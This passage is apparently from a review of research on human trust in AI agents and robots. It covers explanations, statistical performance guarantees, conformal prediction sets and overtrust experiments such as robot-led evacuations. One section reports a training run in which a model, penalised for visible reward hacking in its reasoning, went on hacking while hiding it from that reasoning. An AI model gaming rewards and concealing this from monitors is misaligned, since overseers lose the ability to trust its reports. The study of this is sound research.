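Participants found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building, so they could judge it by its record, an implicit assurance, as well as by its explanations, which are explicit ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who worked with the perfect robot never had a reason to examine what it told them. Trust also had little room to rise, since it was already 6.39 out of 7 without an explanation. With only 21 to 30 people in each high-ability group, the experiment may have missed a real benefit. Mission success rose from 77.4%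 to over 90%, which would matter if it were not due to chance.

If the result holds more widely, explanations help most when the user has little experience of the agent or has seen it fail. This is a problem when an agent rarely fails. A planner that makes a mistake at one junction in 100 has a 79% chance of getting through 24 junctions without one (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). By then the supervisor may have stopped reading its explanations and would miss one that mentions a failed sensor. A designer could keep her attention by showing explanations only when something unusual happens, such as conflicting readings from two sensors.

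*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a 2026 experiment, compared what people were told about an AI system with what they saw it do. In the experiment, 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the pixels that had influenced it most. Beforehand, each participant received one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples, and others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fullest also warned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

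The warning made little difference. Compared with the shortest introduction, it affected people's ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently. It had no clear effect on their overall trust once the researchers allowed for earlier attitudes and knowledge. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either. A general warning doesn't identify which predictions are fragile, so it gives users little help with any one case.

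The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' case-by-case trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. But part of that difference comes from how calibration is calculated. Someone who gives every prediction a trust rating of 70% will be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right half the time, even if they learned nothing from either. In the unadjusted trust ratings, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction 5.4%. The experiment therefore supports the researchers' conclusion less strongly than the 31% and 3% figures suggest.

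### What plausible explanations do

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran an earlier and broader comparison. They gave 286 people 14 questions about imaginary characters, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong on five. One group received no explanations. Each of the other seven received a different kind, such as a decision tree, similar past cases, probabilities for each answer or a *counterfactual*, which describes how the situation would have to change for another answer to be more likely.

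People who rated the explanations as clearer and more useful also trusted the agent more (a correlation of 0.56) and answered slightly more accurately (0.15). But no kind of explanation significantly changed trust, accuracy, or how often people accepted the agent's correct or incorrect advice. Counterfactuals received the highest ratings and probabilities the lowest, but a designer who chose between them on that basis would have had no evidence that the choice improved users' decisions.

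The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when the agent's suggestion was wrong, they wrote one that supported it. Even the decision tree was not the model that produced the suggestion. The experiment therefore tested plausible explanations rather than faithful ones, and it cannot show whether people would have benefited from seeing an agent's real reasons.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) examines explanations that come from the agent's own program. A BDI agent chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so software can extract the reasons for an action from the agent's tree of goals and plans. A *full* explanation answers "why did you do X?" with all of those reasons. A *contrastive* explanation answers "why did you do X instead of Y?" and leaves out any reason that applies equally to both.

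In Winikoff's example, an agent picks up its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a staff kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow someone else's card, the contrastive explanation keeps only two parts: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. In 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, full explanations could grow well beyond ten parts, while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

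Winikoff then showed descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to people who received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After exclusions, 104 responses remained. Median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. The group without explanations did not differ significantly in trust from either of the other groups. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given the full one.

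Length may be one reason, since Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. A contrastive explanation can also address the wrong alternative. In one scenario, it covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full explanation. An escort supervisor who wonders why the vehicle didn't go straight on will learn little from an explanation of why it didn't turn back, so the safest design lets her name the alternative she has in mind.

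Participants in this experiment only read about the systems, which behaved properly. More trust was therefore appropriate, but the results do not show whether either kind of explanation would help someone notice a mistake.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

An explanation is evidence about whether a decision is good, and its value depends on how much more often explanations of good decisions convince the user than explanations of bad ones. Suppose the escort planner's plan is good in 60 of 100 runs, and the supervisor finds its explanation convincing for 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. She will be convinced 66 times, and the plan will be good in 54 of those runs, or 82%. When she isn't convinced, it will be good in only 6 of 34 runs, or 18%. If she relies on the planner only when the explanation convinces her, she will avoid 28 of the 40 bad plans.

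Now suppose that a more fluent program writes convincing explanations for 90% of plans, good and bad alike. After she reads a convincing explanation, the chance that the plan is good is still 60%, the same as before she read it. If she still approves every plan with a convincing explanation, she will approve 36 of the 40 bad plans instead of 12.

This fits much of the evidence. Explanations from Wang and colleagues' faulty robot reduced errors because its readings looked different when it was likely to be wrong, and because participants could safely use protective gear instead. Over-reliance can increase when the explanation supports whatever the agent decided and the user cannot check it. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people agreed more with a tool that explained itself, even when it was wrong. Silva and colleagues' own participants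 saw equally one-sided explanations but did not agree more, which suggests that such explanations don't always increase reliance.

Timing also matters. In their 2003 experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told people in advance why an automated aid might make mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to an excuse, since it led people to trust an unreliable aid more without helping them identify its errors. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, even when the AI explains itself. The escort supervisor could likewise mark her preferred route before the vehicle displays its own.

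### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Users and developers often read this text as an explanation of the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be part of what causes the answer, because the model uses its earlier steps as input when it produces the later ones. But it may omit some of what influenced the answer, so it is only partly like a decision tree that the user can read.

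Training can make an explanation less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A coding model might, for example, write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

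Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. Google's run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

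The change also affects what a user can infer from clean-looking reasoning. Suppose that 10% of solutions were hacks at the start and that the number rose by 26%, matching the rise in signs of hacking in the solutions. If honest solutions never mention hacking, about one clean-looking solution in 80 was a hack at the start of training, compared with one in 20 at the end. The reasoning had become a worse assurance, even though it made hacking appear less common.

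Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning, but a model may be able to shape the text for other reasons. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their chain of thought. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. Google could detect the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, but a user who delegates a task to avoid examining the solution can judge the work only by the reasoning.

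## What does a performance guarantee promise?

A performance guarantee is a bound on how often an agent fails, provided that stated assumptions hold. A confidence report, by contrast, is only as good as the agent's own model. If engineers guarantee that the escort vehicle fails on at most 1% of missions, the bound can be correct even if the planner judges its own chances badly. The supervisor has to decide whether today's mission meets the assumptions. Some guarantees rest on proofs that software meets its specification, and others rest on statistics. The simplest statistical guarantee comes from counting failures in tests.

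### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose engineers send the vehicle on 300 test escorts and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

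If a vehicle completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a vehicle with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) adds that the standard formula for confidence bounds does not work when there are no failures, while 3/n is very accurate for large n.

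The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that this vehicle is safe. Suppose one new planner in 100 is good and fails 0.1% of the time, while the rest fail 2% of the time. A good planner has a 74% chance of completing the test with no failures and a bad one has a 0.23% chance, but bad planners are so common that they make up almost a quarter of those that pass.

The bound also requires independent runs and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule points out. Suppose the engineers used only ten road networks and ran each one 30 times, and the vehicle did the same thing each time it repeated a network. They have only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26%. Or suppose that 15 of the 300 runs took place in fog. For fog alone the bound is 18%, so a supervisor who sends the vehicle out in a foggy month can't rely on the 1% bound.

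The test record gives no bound on the failure rate for kinds of road the engineers never tested. If one mission in five uses such roads, and the vehicle fails on 10% of those missions but only 1% of the others, its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A similar problem arises when a pursuer learns from earlier escorts, because the engineers tested the vehicle against the pursuer's old habits.

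### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered another kind of statistical guarantee, conformal prediction, in the 1990s. The agent gives a set of answers instead of one, and the method bounds how often the set leaves out the right answer. In the version that *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes, engineers retrain the model for each trial answer. The common *split* version avoids this by holding back some cases from training. Applied to the escort vehicle, it has four steps:

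1. Engineers collect n cases that the planner was not trained on and whose right answers they know. Here they use 99 junctions at which experts have marked the best move.
2. They give each junction a score, which is 1 minus the probability the planner gave to the right move. A high score means the planner thought the right move unlikely.
3. They choose an error rate α, here 0.1, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 junctions the rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.82.
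4. At a new junction, the vehicle keeps every move with a score of at most 0.82, which means every move with a probability of at least 0.18.

If the planner gives 0.55 to going straight on, 0.30 to turning left, 0.10 to turning right, 0.04 to going back and 0.01 to staying put, the set contains going straight on and turning left. If it gives 0.93 to going straight on, the set contains only that move.

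Hullman, Wu and colleagues explain why this works in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). The method assumes that the 99 old junctions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to come in any order. The score of the right move at the new junction is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it cannot exceed the threshold, and the right move is in the set. The set's *coverage*, the percentage of the time it contains the right move, is therefore at least 90%.

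The argument holds even if the planner is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor planner produces larger sets, which *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) calls "formally valid but practically useless" when they become uninformative. Too little data also makes the sets larger. With only eight test junctions, the required rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, one more than the number of junctions, so the vehicle has to keep all five moves every time.

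### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask its user a question. In one example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction uses these to shorten the list to a prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose. If the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the bound on how often that happens is also a bound on how often the robot fails at the task.

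Tasks with several steps are harder because each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are no longer exchangeable. Ren and colleagues treated a whole task as one case, with a score that depends on the step at which the model gave the right option the lowest probability. They also allowed for an unlucky choice of calibration examples. With 99 examples, the long-run coverage of a 90% threshold has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so it could easily be 87%. They used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that 99% of calibration sets that size would meet the target.

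They tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, with questions | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, without questions | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, with questions | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, without questions | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

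The sorting robot met its target almost exactly, but it needed help in 92% of trials, so its user could hardly have left it unattended. In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target but its completed tasks fell short, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step, not whether the robot succeeds in grasping and moving things. Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that favoured the options labelled D and E whatever they contained. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it kept the guarantee by giving the user more work, asking for help in 86% of cases.

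These language models are long out of date, and later work has focused on the two weaknesses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner so that its sets more often contain a single action, and reports substantially fewer requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also attributes excessive requests to overly large sets. In its method, a model first lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and the robot asks less often as a result. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the gap between plans and completed tasks. It studies models that turn images and instructions directly into movements, and sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure.

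The method is also used beyond robots. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an agent's answer to a question many times, ranks the different answers by frequency, and uses conformal calibration to determine how many of them the user should see.

### Coverage is an average

A coverage of 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of junctions are easy and 20% are hard, and the set contains the right move at 97% of the easy ones but only 62% of the hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a supervisor at a hard junction has much less protection than the average.

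You can sometimes tell from a set that the 90% average doesn't apply to it. A set that contains all five moves certainly includes the right one. If this happens at one junction in ten, the other sets need to be right only about 89% of the time for the average to reach 90%.

The difference matters most for an agent that acts without asking for help when only one option remains. Suppose a vehicle asks for help at 70% of junctions, and the right move is among its options at 98% of these. The 90% guarantee would still hold if the vehicle were right at only 71% of the junctions where it doesn't ask (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 71% ≈ 90%). The guarantee therefore does not establish that the vehicle is most reliable when it doesn't ask, though its supervisor would probably assume so.

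Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Engineers can get a weaker guarantee by calibrating a separate threshold for each group they name in advance, such as easy and hard junctions. Each group then has its own 90% coverage guarantee, but this takes more data, and coverage may still differ between two hard junctions.

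### How a guarantee can undermine its own assumptions

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable. A user who trusts the guarantee can break this assumption.

The vehicle with 97% coverage at easy junctions and 62% at hard ones averaged 90% because only 20% of junctions were hard when engineers calibrated it. Told that coverage is "guaranteed to be 90%", the supervisor starts sending the vehicle on missions she would once have refused, until half of the junctions are hard. Coverage falls to 79.5%, although the vehicle has not changed. If she drives the easy roads herself and delegates only the hard ones, coverage falls to 62%. The bound from 300 clean test runs has the same weakness, since it encourages supervisors to try missions unlike the tests.

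This argument is mathematical, and it doesn't show how often users respond to guarantees in this way. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier experiment in which researchers changed the mix of cases themselves. Babbar and colleagues had hand-picked images to highlight the model's errors or its smaller sets, which made the images unlike the calibration data and invalidated the coverage guarantee. A supervisor who decides which missions to delegate also selects cases, usually without thinking of it as a statistical problem.

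Separate thresholds for easy and hard junctions would solve the problem in this example, because each group would keep its coverage whatever the mix of junctions. They would not help if the supervisor began to choose harder missions within a group. Hullman and colleagues describe how engineers can also give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, if they know how conditions have shifted, or adjust the threshold after recent errors. The second method works only if someone finds out the right answer.

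When the assumption fails, coverage may fall only moderately. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, calibrated prediction sets on ordinary photographs and then applied them to images distorted by blur, snow or frost. The target was 95%, and coverage on the distorted images tended to stay around 80% because the sets grew much larger. This depended on the particular model and distortions, and the mathematics did not guarantee it.

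### Do people decide better with prediction sets?

A set with good coverage helps a user only if she can pick the right answer from it. Cresswell and colleagues tested this with 450 people on three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, judging the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants had no help, others always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the rest saw conformal sets, which varied in size but had about the same coverage as the sets of three.

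People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw three answers. Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people larger sets with the same target coverage, and this group was right 56.9% of the time. Smaller sets therefore seem to explain part of the benefit, and people gained most when the set contained only one answer. But the model's first choice was more accurate than people with conformal sets on the emotion task, where it was right 67.2% of the time, and on the names task.

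A more demanding test is whether a set helps more than the model's single best answer. Zhang and colleagues asked about 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the 16 images were distorted. The table gives accuracy for all images and for two groups of hard distorted ones:

| Help | All images | Hard, sets of about 30 labels | Hard, sets of about 91 labels |
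|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 52% |
| Best answer, with confidence | 63% | 17% | 41% |
| Ten best answers, with confidence | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 66% | 45% | 51% |

Overall, people did much better with help from the model than without it, but the form of help made little difference. The sets were most useful for hard images where the model's best answer was wrong but the set still contained the right label. For the images with the largest sets, people did as well with no help. People did worst with the sets on easy distorted images, where their accuracy was 80%, compared with 90% when they saw the single best answer. The overall advantage of three percentage points therefore depends on how many hard images the researchers included.

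According to Hullman and colleagues, one reason sets can be hard to use is that they don't show which member is most likely. Suppose the escort supervisor learns that the pursuer is at either the north or the south exit. If she prepares for the worst case, she will wait, but she would probably leave by the south exit if she knew that the pursuer was 95% likely to be at the north one. Sets may also contain answers that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for cell images with several experts' labels and found that sets which reliably covered the true class often included unlikely classes too.

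Setting a separate threshold for each group can also backfire. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people three classification tasks. In one, participants guessed the occupations of people in photographs, and the model was less accurate for older people than for younger ones. With one threshold for everybody, the sets improved participants' odds of a correct answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for those of older people. When the researchers equalised coverage across age groups, the odds improved by 37% for younger people but fell by 9% for older people. Equal coverage required much larger sets for the groups on which the model was less accurate, and larger sets are less helpful. Some of the results for individual groups were not statistically significant, but equal coverage widened the gap in benefit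 between groups on all three tasks.

Later work gives the agent more control over what the user sees or does. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. In one version, an AI agent narrowed the available actions and the player had to choose from those left. These players did about 30% better than people who played alone and over 2% better than the agent, which shows that the players contributed something. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses data from earlier labelling experiments to learn when to show people a prediction set and when to withhold it. Withholding it would suit the images on which Zhang and colleagues' participants did as well without help.

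### What a user understands by "guaranteed"

An everyday guarantee is a promise about the item the customer bought, and someone usually has to make good if it fails. A coverage guarantee allows for a known share of failures, so it promises nothing about any single mission, and nobody owes the supervisor anything if hers is one of the failures.

Even specialists describe coverage as if it applied to individual cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning an average over cases, but then presents the method as a source of individual bounds for personalised medicine. Hullman and colleagues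 compare such mistakes to the common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, an error researchers also make.

The experiments do not show how lay users understand the coverage figure. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people misread it. In the first experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, the stated coverage on the three tasks was 94%, 92% and 98%, and participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. They may have taken the figure seriously, but these averages cannot show whether they thought it applied to every set. The text on the screen encouraged them to think so, with the wording "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options listed.

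A designer could describe the evidence instead of using the word "guaranteed". The escort display might read: "At 400 test junctions, the best move was on a list like this nine times out of ten. None of the tests took place in fog." The supervisor can look out of the window to check for fog. An experiment could test whether people would read this more accurately than "90% guaranteed" and whether it would stop them from sending the vehicle into fog.

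## What do users infer from behaviour and appearance?

Users form beliefs about an agent from whatever they perceive, including features that designers did not intend as messages. The escort supervisor may read a notice about coverage, but she also sees the vehicle hesitate at a junction, hears its gearbox grind and notices that the warning light is off. Any of these observations may act as an implicit assurance.

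A feature can change a user's trust only if she notices it and takes it as a sign of something. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) found that people can miss even gross failures. In pilot runs, a robot guided participants through a virtual maze and failed in various ways. One version nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, but participants did not realise it had failed because they did not understand that it was colliding. Another searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Users can also react to features that have nothing to do with the agent's ability.

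### Observed reliability

Many experiments on implicit assurances have studied reliability, which users cannot observe directly. As Israelsen points out, users see successes and failures one at a time and build a rough statistical model from them.

Their conclusions also depend on earlier experience. In experiments by Riley, which Israelsen describes, 30 students and 34 professional pilots could use an automated aid whose reliability varied. The pilots used the automation more, but both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. A simple model treats earlier experience as if it were extra runs. If a user arrives with *a* successes and *b* failures in mind and then sees *s* successes in *n* runs, her estimate of the agent's reliability is

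(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Suppose a supervisor who has worked with good vehicles starts as if she had already seen the escort vehicle succeed nine times and fail once, and a newcomer starts as if he had seen one of each. Both then watch it succeed in seven of ten runs. The experienced supervisor estimates its reliability at 80% and the newcomer at 67%. After 70 successes in 100 runs, their estimates are 72% and 70%, so their starting assumptions matter mostly in the early runs.

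The model also fits an experiment by Freedy and colleagues, in which operators supervised an armed ground vehicle in a tactical game. Operators were more likely to use a vehicle of medium ability if they had previously worked with a good one than with a poor one. If they had judged it by contrast, the good vehicle would have made the medium one look worse. They also learned to trust a vehicle of low ability if it behaved consistently, as Muir and Moray's operators had done with an unreliable pump. But Israelsen questions Muir and Moray's attempt to separate competence from predictability, because it had only six participants.

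Observed reliability can also outweigh explicit assurances, which may be why explanations made little difference to people who worked with Wang and colleagues' faultless robot.

### A faulty robot in a friend's house

Errors can make people describe a robot less favourably without changing what they do for it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. For some participants, it moved smoothly and did what they selected, while for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

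The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but were about as willing to comply with its requests. With only 40 people in two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in compliance. The type of request did matter, including whether its effects could be undone, as they can when letters are thrown in a bin but not when juice is poured into a plant.

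In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same researchers sorted the reasons participants gave for their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had just followed instructions, eight mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and six expressed regret. The researchers did not directly ask participants whether the experiment had influenced them, so it may have influenced more than eight.

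Israelsen suggests another explanation, that participants may have doubted the robot but trusted whoever designed it. Some described the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, and one said, "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately". If this explanation is right, the faults made participants think the robot was less competent, but they complied because of what they believed about its makers. That belief is not one of the three targets that Israelsen and Ahmed chose for assurances, so a more accurate report on the robot's competence might not have changed what people did.

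The participants may instead have obeyed the robot only because they trusted the university not to let them do any real harm. In that case, they would have no reason to obey a faulty robot at home, though a buyer who trusts the manufacturer might still do so.

Odd behaviour can even make a robot more appealing. Salem and colleagues cite their earlier experiment in which a humanoid robot sometimes made gestures that did not suit the situation. People found it more humanlike and likeable, although it was less reliable and predictable, so measuring only likeability could lead a designer to keep the fault.

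### An emergency guide that had lost its way

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known result of this kind. A robot led people to a meeting room, and the researchers then tested whether they would follow it in a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly students, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove round in circles before it found the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

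While the participants read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by, marked with exit signs, was in another direction. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

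*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports figures for all 42 volunteers. Of the 29 who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. These counts combine following the robot with standing beside it in a smoky corridor, which is a different behaviour but may be just as dangerous.

The groups are too small to show that earlier errors made no difference. All 13 people who saw poor guidance in the main experiment followed the robot anyway. That result is still compatible with up to 21% of people refusing to follow a robot that had guided them badly, by the same calculation that gives a 1% bound for 300 clean test runs. The experiment does show that most people will follow such a robot under these conditions.

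Robinette and colleagues had expected otherwise because of their experiment with a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, people chose whether to use a robot guide. Some could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, while others had to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Overall, stated trust was 53% lower after poor guidance than after good guidance, and it correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745). The table compares the effect of earlier errors across settings.

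| Setting | Stated trust after errors | Behaviour after errors |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze with a bonus | Fell | Use of the robot fell by 30% |
| Virtual maze as an emergency | Fell about as much as use did | Use of the robot fell by 50% |
| Robot in a friend's house | Significantly lower | No clear change in compliance |
| Building filled with smoke | 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it | 27 of 29 followed or stood by it |

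In the bonus version, people who had lost trust in the robot said they kept using it because it was better than no guide. The 81% in the last row is also weak evidence of trust, because participants answered after following the robot, and Wagner thinks they based their answers on what they had just done.

### Why did people follow it?

Participants may not have thought that the robot getting lost on the way to a meeting had any bearing on an evacuation, since most of them had noticed the mistake. The researchers' account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* supports this explanation. The only way they found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself, and even then some people followed.

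The setting may also have mattered more than the robot. Participants may have felt safe in a university building, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Some told the researchers they had not felt in immediate danger. But people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so disbelief cannot explain every case.

The third explanation is that many participants made no decision. Wagner reports that many did not notice the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot, and he cites evidence that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. Someone who doesn't know there is another way out has not weighed up whether to depend on the robot. She appears to trust it, but she may have followed it only because it was the brightest object in the corridor. Georgia Tech's account suggests that the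 robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, and *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people at risk may want to shift responsibility onto it.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because every participant met the same robot in the smoke. It would be useful to repeat it with an illuminated arrow instead of the robot. If people followed the arrow just as often, beliefs about robots would explain little. If they followed it less, researchers could add the robot's features one at a time, such as its movement or the words on its side.

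Under any of these explanations, the escort supervisor may have watched the vehicle take a wrong turn on a practice drive and still follow its route without question when the pursuer appears. A designer can't rely on her memory of earlier errors to protect her, and should show the warning when she has to choose.

### Timing

People also read meaning into delays. Israelsen draws this conclusion from an experiment in *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (Wu, Paeng and colleagues, 2016), which recruited 230 people online and 32 in a laboratory to play a game against a program that they believed was either a robot or a person. In each of 16 rounds, both players started with ten coins and entrusted between one and ten of them to the other. Each player then chose whether to keep the other's coins or return them, and returned coins doubled. If one player entrusted three coins and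 the other five, and both returned them, they ended the round with 13 and 15. If the first player kept the five coins and the second still returned the three, they ended with 18 and 5. The number of coins a player entrusted therefore measured trust.

The same program chose the moves in both conditions. It began by entrusting three coins, entrusted more when things went well, and kept its partner's coins in the eighth round if neither player had done so earlier. Online participants first entrusted an average of 5.0 coins to either opponent. Just before the betrayal, they entrusted 7.2 to the "robot" and 6.8 to the "human".

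Israelsen attributes the difference partly to consistency, because the "robot" always moved at once, while the researchers had added random pauses before the "human" player's moves to make it more believable. Since the label and the pauses changed together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered. Separating them would require two more groups, one with a "human" that moved at once and one with a "robot" that paused. Players' motives also differed, which may have affected the result because someone who wants to win may entrust less. Of those who thought they were playing a person, 24% mainly wanted to beat their opponent, compared with 9% of those who thought they were playing a robot.

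The result is also small. Wu and colleagues conclude that people trusted robots more across all rounds, but the statistical test they report seems to show only that the gap between the two conditions changed from round to round. The laboratory groups did not differ significantly. In the questionnaires, participants rated humans slightly more trustworthy than robots, by 0.3 points online and 0.6 in the laboratory on a seven-point scale. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pauses lower trust.

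A pause could even be informative. If the escort vehicle's planner takes longer when routes are almost equally good, a supervisor could learn that a slow answer means a close decision. But that inference would mislead her if the delay came from a poor radio link.

### Presence and looks

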